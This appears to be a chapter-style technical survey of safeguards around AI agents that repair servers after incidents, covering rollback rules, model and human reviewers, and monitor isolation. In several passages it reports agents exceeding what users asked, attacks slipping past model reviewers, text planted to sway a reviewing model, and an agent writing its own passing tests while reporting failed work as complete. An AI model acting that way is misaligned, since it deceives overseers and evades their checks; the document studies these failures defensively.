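Both configurations are faulty here, so the wrapper needs to record which plans have failed and reject them until something relevant has changed. It also needs a limit on attempts and a safe state to end in when the agent reaches that limit. The hysteresis described earlier, with different limits for switching away and switching back, does not help in this case because it addresses measurements that hover around a threshold.

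### STRATUS and its no-regression rule

The remaining type of trigger is a worsening severity score. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) bases a formal safety rule on such a score. It has four agents, one each for detecting failures, diagnosing them, carrying out repairs and undoing repairs. Only the repair and undo agents may change the system, and conventional code controls which agent runs when.

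The severity of a system state s is

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of alerts, |V| is the number of violated service-level agreements (promises about, for example, a service's availability), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines, which represents lost capacity. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If the whole system is unavailable, its severity is infinite.

STRATUS treats each repair plan as a transaction:

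1. **Checkpoint.** It records the state before the first command.
2. **Execute.** It runs the plan's commands in order.
3. **Commit or abort.** It keeps the result if the system has not crashed and severity is no higher than at the checkpoint. Otherwise it undoes the plan.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting property Transactional No-Regression. It rests on three assumptions:

- **One writer.** Only one agent at a time can change the system.
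- **Faithful undo.** After an abort, the undo restores the checkpoint exactly.
- **A bounded risk window.** No transaction has more than K commands. STRATUS sets K to 20.

The guarantee covers "visible" states, meaning those outside a transaction. If severity is b when STRATUS first detects the failure, no later visible state has a severity above b. The proof is by induction. The starting state has severity b. Suppose the current visible state has a severity of at most b. Reading from the system leaves the state unchanged, the rule lets a transaction commit only if severity is no higher than before, and undoing an aborted transaction restores the earlier state. The next visible state therefore also has a severity of at most b.

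In one of the paper's examples, STRATUS moves work off a faulty machine. It first stops sending the machine new tasks and removes the existing ones, then starts copies elsewhere. Severity rises from 12 to 18, then falls to 9. STRATUS commits the change because the rule compares only the final severity with the starting one. In another example, a plan installs a faulty version of a program. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS aborts and returns the system to a severity of 15.

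The rule accepts a result that is equally bad, so it prevents regression without ensuring progress. STRATUS considers a repair successful only if the original alert has cleared, users' requests succeed, and the system's components are healthy. In one test problem, a service started with the wrong program file, and 115 of 117 test requests failed even though all its components appeared healthy. STRATUS kept working and corrected the file, after which none of 120 requests failed.

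The paper is less clear about partial repairs. Under its formal rule, STRATUS would keep a change that lowered severity from 15 to 11 even if the failure remained, but the paper's description of the experiments has STRATUS returning to the original state after an unsuccessful attempt. An engineer copying the design has to choose between these behaviors. Keeping partial repairs saves work but leaves more changes to sort out later.

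### How much does the undo contribute?

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on two sets of simulated cloud failures. They also removed parts of the system to measure what each one contributed:

| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | Average time on AIOpsLab | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 solved (69.2%) | 812 seconds | 9 solved (50.0%) |
| One attempt only | 2 solved (15.4%) | 73 seconds | 2 solved (11.1%) |
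| Several attempts, no undo | 3 solved (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | 9 solved (50.0%) |

Undo seems to matter a great deal for STRATUS on AIOpsLab. When each retry started from whatever state the last attempt had left behind, retrying solved only one more problem. Undo let STRATUS retry up to nine times from a clean state, and it retried at least once in over 80% of the problems.

The effect may be smaller than it appears, for two reasons. AIOpsLab's own reference agent, which has no undo, solved six of the 13 problems with the same model, so the version of STRATUS limited to one attempt is a weak baseline. The 69.2% is also the best result from five settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Chen and colleagues tried all five on the same 13 problems, and the other four scored between 33.3% and 56.4%.

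On ITBench, the undo did not change the number of problems solved. In eight problems, restarting the failed components was enough to remove the fault, because the fault injector did not recognise the new copies. A real misconfiguration would normally survive a restart. Chen and colleagues point out that agents' changes can have side effects that trigger no alert and may accumulate without an undo. This is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from the ITBench scores.

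#### Results with 2026 models

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, tested newer models on 90 problems. Several of the researchers also worked on STRATUS. They injected real defects, concealed the injection software from the agents, and checked the live system instead of relying on alerts. They also ran every problem a second time with "noise", meaning brief unrelated faults that clear up by themselves. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent repaired the failure:

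| Agent and model | All problems | All, with noise | 13 new failure types | New types, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 30.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 76.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.2% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 12.8% | 23.1% |

Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's narrow lead in the first column to its undo-and-retry mechanism, but they did not test STRATUS without it. Claude Code, a general coding agent, did almost as well there with the same model, and clearly better with noise or new types of failure. A strong model may need the undo less than GPT-4o did, but the two agents differ in too many other ways to be sure.

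Noise also reduced how often STRATUS tried again, and an undo helps only if there is time for another attempt. With Sonnet 4.6 and a wrong diagnosis, STRATUS averaged 3.8 attempts per problem in quiet conditions and 1.6 with noise, where it often reached its 30-minute limit.

An agent can fix a failure through repeated attempts without understanding it. In quiet conditions, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed. This may be good enough for a crashed service, but it is risky after a break-in, because an agent that keeps trying until the symptoms stop may leave the attacker's way in open.

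Continuous operation was much harder. The best of the ten methods that Tian and colleagues tested scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never completed a repair while the fault was active. Time limits explain some of the difficulty, because the faults lasted only four to twelve minutes and each agent session ended after 110 seconds. A repair counted only if the service recovered and stayed healthy, which is a sensible condition for any wrapper that commits changes.

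None of these tests involved a production system. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of cloud reliability research, lists STRATUS's rule among recommended practices for agents but notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

### What the no-regression guarantee leaves out

Users experience the intermediate states that the guarantee treats as hidden. When severity goes 15 → 24 → 30 → 15, the visible record shows no change, but customers were using a system at severity 30 in the meantime. The rule would also accept 12 → 100 → 9. The limit of 20 commands only loosely restricts how long such states last, because one command can take an hour or never finish. Chen and colleagues found that about 10% of the commands from STRATUS with GPT-4o would have hung if the software had not blocked them. The photo-service wrapper should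 also limit how long a plan can run, and abort as soon as severity passes a ceiling instead of waiting for the last command.

A change can lower the severity score and still do damage. Suppose all three weights are 1. Before a change, the photo service has four alerts, one violated agreement and no lost servers, for a severity of 5. Afterwards it has one alert, two violated agreements and one lost server, for a severity of 4. Because the score fell, STRATUS commits the change, even though the service has lost a third of its capacity. STRATUS can also miss delayed damage, such as a disk that fills up 15 hours later, because it compares the scores at the end of the plan.

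STRATUS's single-writer assumption covers only its own agents. Engineers, customers, automatic programs and attackers also change the system. If an attacker adds a login key after the checkpoint, an undo that reverses only the agent's actions leaves the key in place, so the system does not return to its checkpoint state. The proof also assumes that nothing changes while an agent is only reading, so a disk that fails during the diagnosis can raise severity above b even if no agent makes a mistake.

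An attacker may be able to trigger the rollback. After the wrapper disables script execution, the attacker could flood the photo service with requests that fail. The failures would set off alerts and raise the severity, and the wrapper would then reverse the fix that was keeping the attacker out.

Perfect undo is also a strong assumption, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to achieve in practice. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to robot software and found that about 80% of rollbacks succeeded when conditions changed after the upgrade. Even after a rollback, the robots recovered only part of their earlier performance.

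One response is to estimate the chances of a clean reversal before acting. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) gives each proposed action a a rollback-confidence score:

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) × (1 − r(a))

B(a) is the action's blast radius, an estimate of how much of the system it could affect, and B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration. The value r(a) measures how easily engineers can reverse that type of action. It is 0.90 for a configuration rollback and 0.10 for a restart, based on 30 human-labelled recovery records. A restart with a quarter of the largest blast radius scores 1 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.775, and one with the largest scores 0.10. The software allows an action only if its score passes a threshold the operator sets. But if the agent proposes only one action, B(a) equals B_max, so restarting one server and restarting all of them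 would both score 0.10.

STRATUS's severity score doesn't count open security holes, which is its most important omission for security work. Before the clean-up, the photo service may have no alerts and a severity of 0, because the attacker is quiet and the site works. The fix closes the hole but breaks the thumbnails, which raises one alert. Because severity has increased, the rule aborts the fix and restores the configuration that lets the attacker run scripts, even though this satisfies the guarantee. A strict undo would also put the web shell back.

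Before any rollback, the wrapper should check whether the old state contains a hole that the current one doesn't. Adding a fourth term for known holes would not solve this problem, because cleared alerts could still offset that term.

### Four outcomes and what to do about them

The exploit tests and the health checks together give four possible outcomes. An inconclusive exploit test counts as "open".

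| Exploit | Service | Action | On the photo service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Healthy | Keep the change and continue to watch | Go on from server 1 to servers 2 and 3 |
| Closed | Unhealthy | Keep the fix and repair what it broke. If the damage is too great, isolate the vulnerable part before rolling back | Move the thumbnail script to a folder that accepts no uploads |
| Open | Healthy | Isolate the vulnerable part and try another fix | Take the upload page offline and let customers view their albums |
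| Open | Unhealthy | Isolate the vulnerable part, reverse the harmful change and call a person | Take the upload page offline, then load configuration 41 |

Isolation means cutting off the vulnerable part so that an attacker can't reach it. For the upload page, engineers can prepare a typed action in advance that makes the load balancer refuse both uploads and requests for scripts in the upload folder. It has to block both because an attacker who has already uploaded a web shell can use it without uploading anything else. Isolation must also come before the rollback, or the vulnerability will be exposed between the two steps.

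Isolation doesn't remove an attacker who has another way in, and it interrupts a service that customers may be paying for. It can also fail, so the wrapper has to check from outside that the upload page is unreachable.

Even in the last row, the wrapper should not restore everything. If the plan also replaced the database password, a complete rollback would make the stolen password valid again. The web shell should stay in quarantine for the same reason. Engineers can mark such steps in advance so the wrapper never reverses them automatically, and test that the rest of the rollback works without them.

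According to figures that Tian and colleagues cite, mistakes in code and configuration cause about 40% of serious incidents in one large cloud service. When a recent change caused an ordinary fault and the old version had no known security hole, rolling back is usually the quickest repair, and nobody needs to understand the mistake first.

#### What an open hole costs per minute

When a fix closes the hole and breaks the service, the choice depends partly on money. Suppose the broken thumbnails cost the photo service $200 a minute in lost business. Rolling back would stop this loss but reopen the hole, and a second break-in would cost $500,000. If the chance of a break-in is 2% an hour, the expected loss is

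0.02 × $500,000 / 60 ≈ $167 a minute

On these figures, rolling back is cheaper by $33 a minute. If the chance is 5% an hour, the expected loss from rolling back rises to about $417 a minute, and keeping the fix is cheaper by $217 a minute. The two options cost the same when the chance is 2.4% an hour.

Over a three-hour repair, the broken thumbnails would cost $36,000. The chance of at least one break-in in that time would be about 6% at the lower rate, for an expected loss of about $29,000, and about 14% at the higher rate, for an expected loss of about $71,000.

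Nobody can estimate the hourly risk precisely enough to tell 2% from 5%. After a real break-in, it may well be higher than either, because at least one attacker already knows the way in. Averages also hide how large the worst loss could be. A small company might survive losing $36,000 in business but not losing $500,000, even if the chance of the larger loss is only 6%.

Isolation often makes the estimate unnecessary. Taking the upload page offline while customers can still view their albums might cost $80 a minute. The wrapper could do that and restore the old configuration behind the page, at a lower cost than either alternative at both levels of risk. If uploads are most of the business, isolation might cost $1,000 a minute, and keeping the fix would be better. The wrapper can't work out these costs during an incident, so the service's owners should set the figures beforehand and engineers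 should turn them into a fixed rule.

### AIR: a written remedy for each trigger

The actions in the table are remedies that engineers choose before anything goes wrong. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, tested this approach on harm that agents cause themselves. An AIR rule has three parts:

- The **trigger** is the name of a tool. The rule becomes active only when the agent has just used that tool.
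- The **check** describes an incident in ordinary language, for example that a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder.
- The **remedy** tells the agent how to stop the harm and restore a safe state, for example by deleting the copy and then looking for others.

After each step, the agent examines its surroundings and judges whether the check applies. If the check applies, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule, called a guardrail, that blocks similar plans before they run.

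Xiao and colleagues tried this with three agents based on GPT-5 and gave them risky tasks. People judged the results. Added up over all types of risk, they were:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Prevented on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 where a remedy was possible | 535 |
| Acts in a simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

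The coding agent's remedies always worked, but Xiao and colleagues counted only 122 of its 567 incidents as reversible. The rest included deleted files and secrets already posted online. AIR acts only after a tool has run, so the wrapper still has to check irreversible actions before they run.

When Xiao and colleagues removed the written remedies and let the agent work out its own response, success fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser. Responses also took about 30% longer. The browser figures correspond to 43 of 44 incidents and 36 of 47, so they appear to come from different sets, and the real gap may be smaller. The result still favours deciding on a response in advance.

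Guardrails reduced repeated incidents too. Over three rounds, the number fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the coding agent and from 67 to 5 to 2 in the simulated home. The rounds repeated the same tasks and counted only incidents, so they don't show how well the guardrails would work on new tasks or how many harmless plans they would block.

AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks. But the agent completed only eight of the 35 browser tasks, so many may have ended before anything could cause a false alarm. Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from the test sets' risk descriptions, which makes detection easier than it would be for an incident nobody had described. The extra checks made harmless tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

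A wrapper can adopt AIR's structure by storing a remedy alongside each typed action's tests and carrying out the remedy itself. In AIR, the same model that acts also checks whether it has made a mistake, and Xiao and colleagues suggest passing cases where it has low confidence to a person or a separate check.

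## Should another model or a person also judge the change?

The photo-service rules can't check whether a plan makes sense, so an agent that misread the logs could quarantine the legitimate thumbnail script. A second model or an engineer might catch the mistake before it affects customers. But either could also approve the plan, and either review would take time.

### The case for fixed rules alone

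A fixed rule is easy to test and replay, and it can't be persuaded by text. An upload called `security-team-approved-this.jpg` might sway a model that reads the logs, but a rule only compares the name with a pattern. After an incident, the owners can find the rule that allowed the change and correct it.

The main objection is that rules have gaps, partly because they can't take account of purpose. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of adding a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs when a user opens a terminal. An agent needs to do this if its task is to change where the system looks for programs, but the same edit is suspicious if its task is to update a project's README. A fixed rule for the file will be wrong in one of these cases.

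### AgentBouncer: a model decides what the rules leave open

AgentBouncer uses a model to fill such gaps for programming agents. It intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the core of the operating system, for example to delete a file or open a network connection. Before a request takes effect, AgentBouncer looks for a fixed rule or an earlier decision that covers it. If it finds neither, a model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The less obvious the need, the more certain the model must be that the request is safe.

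In one test, a tool called `validate_patch` checked a patch as it was supposed to, but also tried to delete a system file of group passwords. The agent's own record contained only a harmless-looking tool call. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run, so the agent still finished its task.

Joos and Pradel ran 340 attacks and, separately, 85 programming tasks with no attacker:

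| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Fixed rules alone | 0% | 8.2% |
| Fixed rules and a model | 10.6% | 72.9% |

The rules alone had stopped every attack. Adding the model made the agent useful again but let some attacks through. Most of the successful attacks took steps that looked harmless, such as reading a sensitive file. When an attack tried to add malicious code to `.bashrc`, the model could see which file would change but not the new text, and 5 of 20 attempts worked.

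The model decided only about 8 of the 28,000 requests in an average task, yet the time per task rose from 60 to 108 seconds.

The 8.2% makes fixed rules look weaker than they would be for a service like the photo site. The 60 rules had to suit any programming task, and they didn't allow the agent to save changes to the project. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern, and removing a web shell from a known folder is close to being such a task.

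### CyberLLM: a model that can only refuse

Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), in *CyberLLM*, give the model less power. Their system finds and repairs security flaws in car software, and it combines a fixed list with a model's judgement:

action allowed = (fixed list allows it) AND (model agrees)

The fixed list sets out which kinds of action suit each objective. Other fixed checks require that the objective is permitted, that the information comes from authenticated sources and that anything the action writes goes to a trusted destination. The model can veto an action that passes every check, but it can't override a failed check.

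If an attacker persuades this model to approve everything, the fixed rules still apply, so the system is no less safe than with rules alone. But an attacker could also block the clean-up by persuading the model to refuse everything, so there must be a way to refer vetoes to a person.

A veto suits a wrapper whose typed actions already cover the job. On the photo service, it could stop the agent from quarantining the thumbnail script, but it couldn't authorise removing the attacker's scheduled task, because the list has no action for that. A veto also wouldn't have helped in AgentBouncer's tests, where the fixed rules allowed too little for the agent to work.

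After a refusal, CyberLLM plans again with a response at least one level stronger. This makes sense if a mild measure failed to stop an attack. But if the model refused because the plan had the wrong target, a stronger response to the same target would do more damage.

The published results only cover flaw detection. Fixed scanners found 16 of 47 planted flaws, and adding GPT-4o, a 2024 model, raised this to about 33, with no false alarms in two clean files. Petrovic and colleagues conclude that the system never commits an unsafe action without approval, but they didn't measure how many unsafe actions the guard stopped or how many good ones it refused. The logic of the veto is sound, but whether this model is a good judge hasn't been tested.

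### When reviewers share mistakes

Two model reviewers, like two health checks, add little to each other if they miss the same faults. If each misses a share p of harmful plans and their errors have a correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten models that judged other models' answers. If two reviewers each missed 10% of bad changes and their errors had that correlation, about 2.9% of bad changes would get past both (0.01 + 0.21 × 0.09), compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

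Better models may not solve this, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities improved. Evidence is mixed on whether a model from another company would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more similar errors among models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found about as much correlation between models from different providers as between models from the same provider. These studies used test questions and comparisons of answers, so the figures could be quite different for server changes.

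Giving the reviewer better evidence may help more than changing the model. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes software that runs a command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and then shows a model what changed. In one case, a user asked an agent to run a database migration, but the agent's command would also have dropped three tables. Claude Code's automatic reviewer allowed it. The reviewer with the sandbox report, which showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, blocked it. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

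### SHIELDS: two reviewers and a scanner

Hamara, Horne and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELDS*, placed two model reviewers in front of changes to Linux servers. The system starts from the findings of OpenSCAP, a scanner that compares a server's settings with a US defence security checklist. It then works through each finding:

1. **Filter.** Hard-coded rules bar findings about disk partitions and file systems, because a mistake there could destroy data or stop the machine from starting. A model sorts the remaining findings by risk.
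2. **Review.** An agent proposes a fix. One reviewer judges whether it would solve the problem, and the other whether it would disrupt the system.
3. **Execute and scan.** If both approve, the agent runs its commands and the scanner checks the finding again. After a rejection or a failed scan, the agent gets the reasons and can try again, up to three attempts in all.

The model gpt-oss-120b had the best result, fixing 110 of 150 findings (73.3%) on the machine with the most findings. On the machine with the fewest, no model fixed more than 36.4%. The paper also says that the machine with the most findings began with about 250, but doesn't explain why the results count only 150. Measured against 250, the best score would be 44%.

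The study doesn't show what each gate contributed. Hamara and colleagues didn't run the system without either reviewer or report how many plans the reviewers rejected. They acknowledge that overcautious reviewers may have lowered the score. In each run, one model played all the roles, so the reviewers may well have overlooked the same problems as the agent that wrote the fix. The scanner's role is clearer, because it determined which findings counted as fixed.

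The reviewers' approval was also less binding than the design suggests, because the instructions in the paper's appendix tell the agent to proceed with its best plan if the reviewers reject three versions. A wrapper should enforce the rejection in code and stop or call a person instead of proceeding.

The largest omission is service health. The second reviewer is instructed to check that remote login, audit logging and the firewall still run, but the paper reports no results from these checks. The reviewers also didn't consider what software each server was meant to run. A fix that broke the photo service's thumbnails would have counted as a success if the scan passed. Hamara and colleagues leave both this and a formal rollback system to future work.

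### Withholding an action when predictions disagree

A wrapper can also use a model's disagreement with itself as a warning. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, apply this to plans for recovering from an attack. Their software asks a model for N possible next actions and, for each action i, a prediction Tᵢ of how long recovery would then take. In their experiments, "time" means the number of further actions. The software computes a consistency score:

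λ = exp( −(β/N) × Σ (Tᵢ − T̄)² )

T̄ is the average prediction, and β sets how quickly disagreement lowers the score. Identical predictions give λ = 1, and very different ones give a value near 0. If λ is at or below a threshold γ, the software withholds the action and collects feedback, for example by trying the action on a digital twin or asking an expert. Otherwise it picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery time.

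With three actions and β = 0.9, predictions of 10, 11 and 12 steps give λ ≈ 0.55, while predictions of 5, 60 and 120 give practically 0. Hammar and colleagues use the first set as an example of similar estimates, but their experiments used a threshold of 0.9, so the software would withhold the action in both cases. Even 10, 10 and 11 gives only 0.82, so if the model predicts whole numbers, all three must be identical for λ to reach the threshold.

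They chose the threshold from 100 examples in which the preferred action was a hallucination, meaning that it would not bring recovery any closer, and aimed to let through at most 5% of such cases. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the examples. It limits the share of bad proposals that pass, but bad proposals can still make up a larger share of everything that passes. If 90 of 100 proposals are bad and all ten good ones pass, about 4.5 bad ones may pass too, making up 31% of what gets through.

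On recorded data from 25 incidents, removing the threshold raised the rate of hallucinated actions from 2% to 6%. The software requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of these requests were unnecessary. The full method needed about 12 actions to recover, compared with 16 for the best of three general-purpose models from 2025, but nobody ran the plans on a live system.

The method misses errors that the model makes consistently. If the model mistakes the thumbnail script for a web shell, it may propose removing it all three times, with the same prediction each time, and get a perfect score of 1. Low consistency is a good reason to hold a plan, but high consistency shouldn't replace any of the wrapper's other checks.

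### Approval by a person

An engineer may know things that aren't in any log, such as a court order to preserve certain photographs or a sale that starts in an hour. The company can also hold an engineer responsible for a decision, which it can't do with a model. Accountability matters most for irreversible or far-reaching changes, because someone has to answer for damage that a rollback can't repair.

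In practice, people who approve many actions stop examining them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company's model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

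Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. An engineer whose own live service was at risk might be more careful. But the company found that its users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which may mean that they read plans more carefully or that they disagree more often about how to do the work.

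#### How reliable is the model reviewer?

The 89% is for clearly dangerous commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the work's history.

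An outside test produced a much worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the reviewer missed 81% of risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about running IT systems. Many of these actions were edits to project files, which don't go through the reviewer. The scenarios were harder than normal work, but a clean-up after a break-in can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

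#### What the person sees

Many approval prompts give the user too little information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

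*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better prompts help. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is permitted and the file name looks harmless, so the prompt alone gives no reason to refuse.

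Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions with one of four types of prompt:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

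Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step only reorganised those facts. It may have helped too, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The photo-service prompt should therefore show the dry run's results and the customers who would notice the change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether an action can be undone. An engineer learns more from "Delete 1 file, no copy exists" than from the command itself.

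#### Asking less often

Rules written in advance can reduce prompts only if they allow or block actions without asking the user. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. About 40% of these seven went ahead when people approved each action, 46% with a model reviewer and 60% when people had written their own rules. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", so most decisions came back to the same people, who usually approved.

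*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends first refusing what is forbidden, then allowing what is low-risk, and then asking a person about the rest. On the photo service, once the rules and a veto-only model have accepted the plan, the wrapper could quarantine a file or change one server without asking. An engineer would have to approve a permanent deletion, an email to all customers or a change to the shared database. If this produces two requests a week instead of fifty a day, the engineer is more likely to read them.

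Waiting for a person can also prolong an attack. If the engineer is asleep, the wrapper can isolate the upload page and hold the rest of the plan. It should never treat a missing reply as consent to an irreversible change.

### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

Rules, models and people can all reach the wrong decision if the agent controls their evidence. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes 36 programming steps in which the agent Codex CLI added its own tests. Those tests passed every time. In 11 steps, the agent reported the task complete although the program failed more than half of the researcher's hidden tests. An agent that misunderstands the task can write misleading tests without intending to deceive.

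The agent must therefore be unable to change the tests, monitors, logs or backups that others use to judge its work. SHIELDS falls short of this because its repair agent can run commands and edit files on the same machine that the scanner examines, and the paper describes nothing that would stop the agent from altering the scanner or its settings. There is no sign that any model did so, but a passing scan would be stronger evidence if the agent could not change the scanner or its rules.

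AgentBouncer runs in a separate container from the agent's tools, so a malicious tool can't switch it off. Joos and Pradel say that if both run on the same machine without that separation, the fixed rules can block access to AgentBouncer. Claude Code's reviewer has rules against disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions. A model applies those rules, so a wrapper should also enforce them through the operating system.

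The agent's explanations need similar treatment. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool results before the reviewer sees a session, so that neither the agent nor an attacker who has planted text can persuade it to approve an action. Including them made the reviewer worse at recognising overeager actions. Without them, the reviewer can't always tell whether the agent found a target in a database or invented it. A wrapper can look up the target itself and give the reviewer the result.

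On the photo service, the same protection has to cover the alert limits and the servers' logs, which the servers should send to a separate store as they write them. No typed action may change the limits or the logs, so an engineer has to correct a wrong alert limit. The engineer's approval also has to reach the wrapper through a separate login. Otherwise, an agent could approve its own plan by writing "approved by the engineer" into a request.
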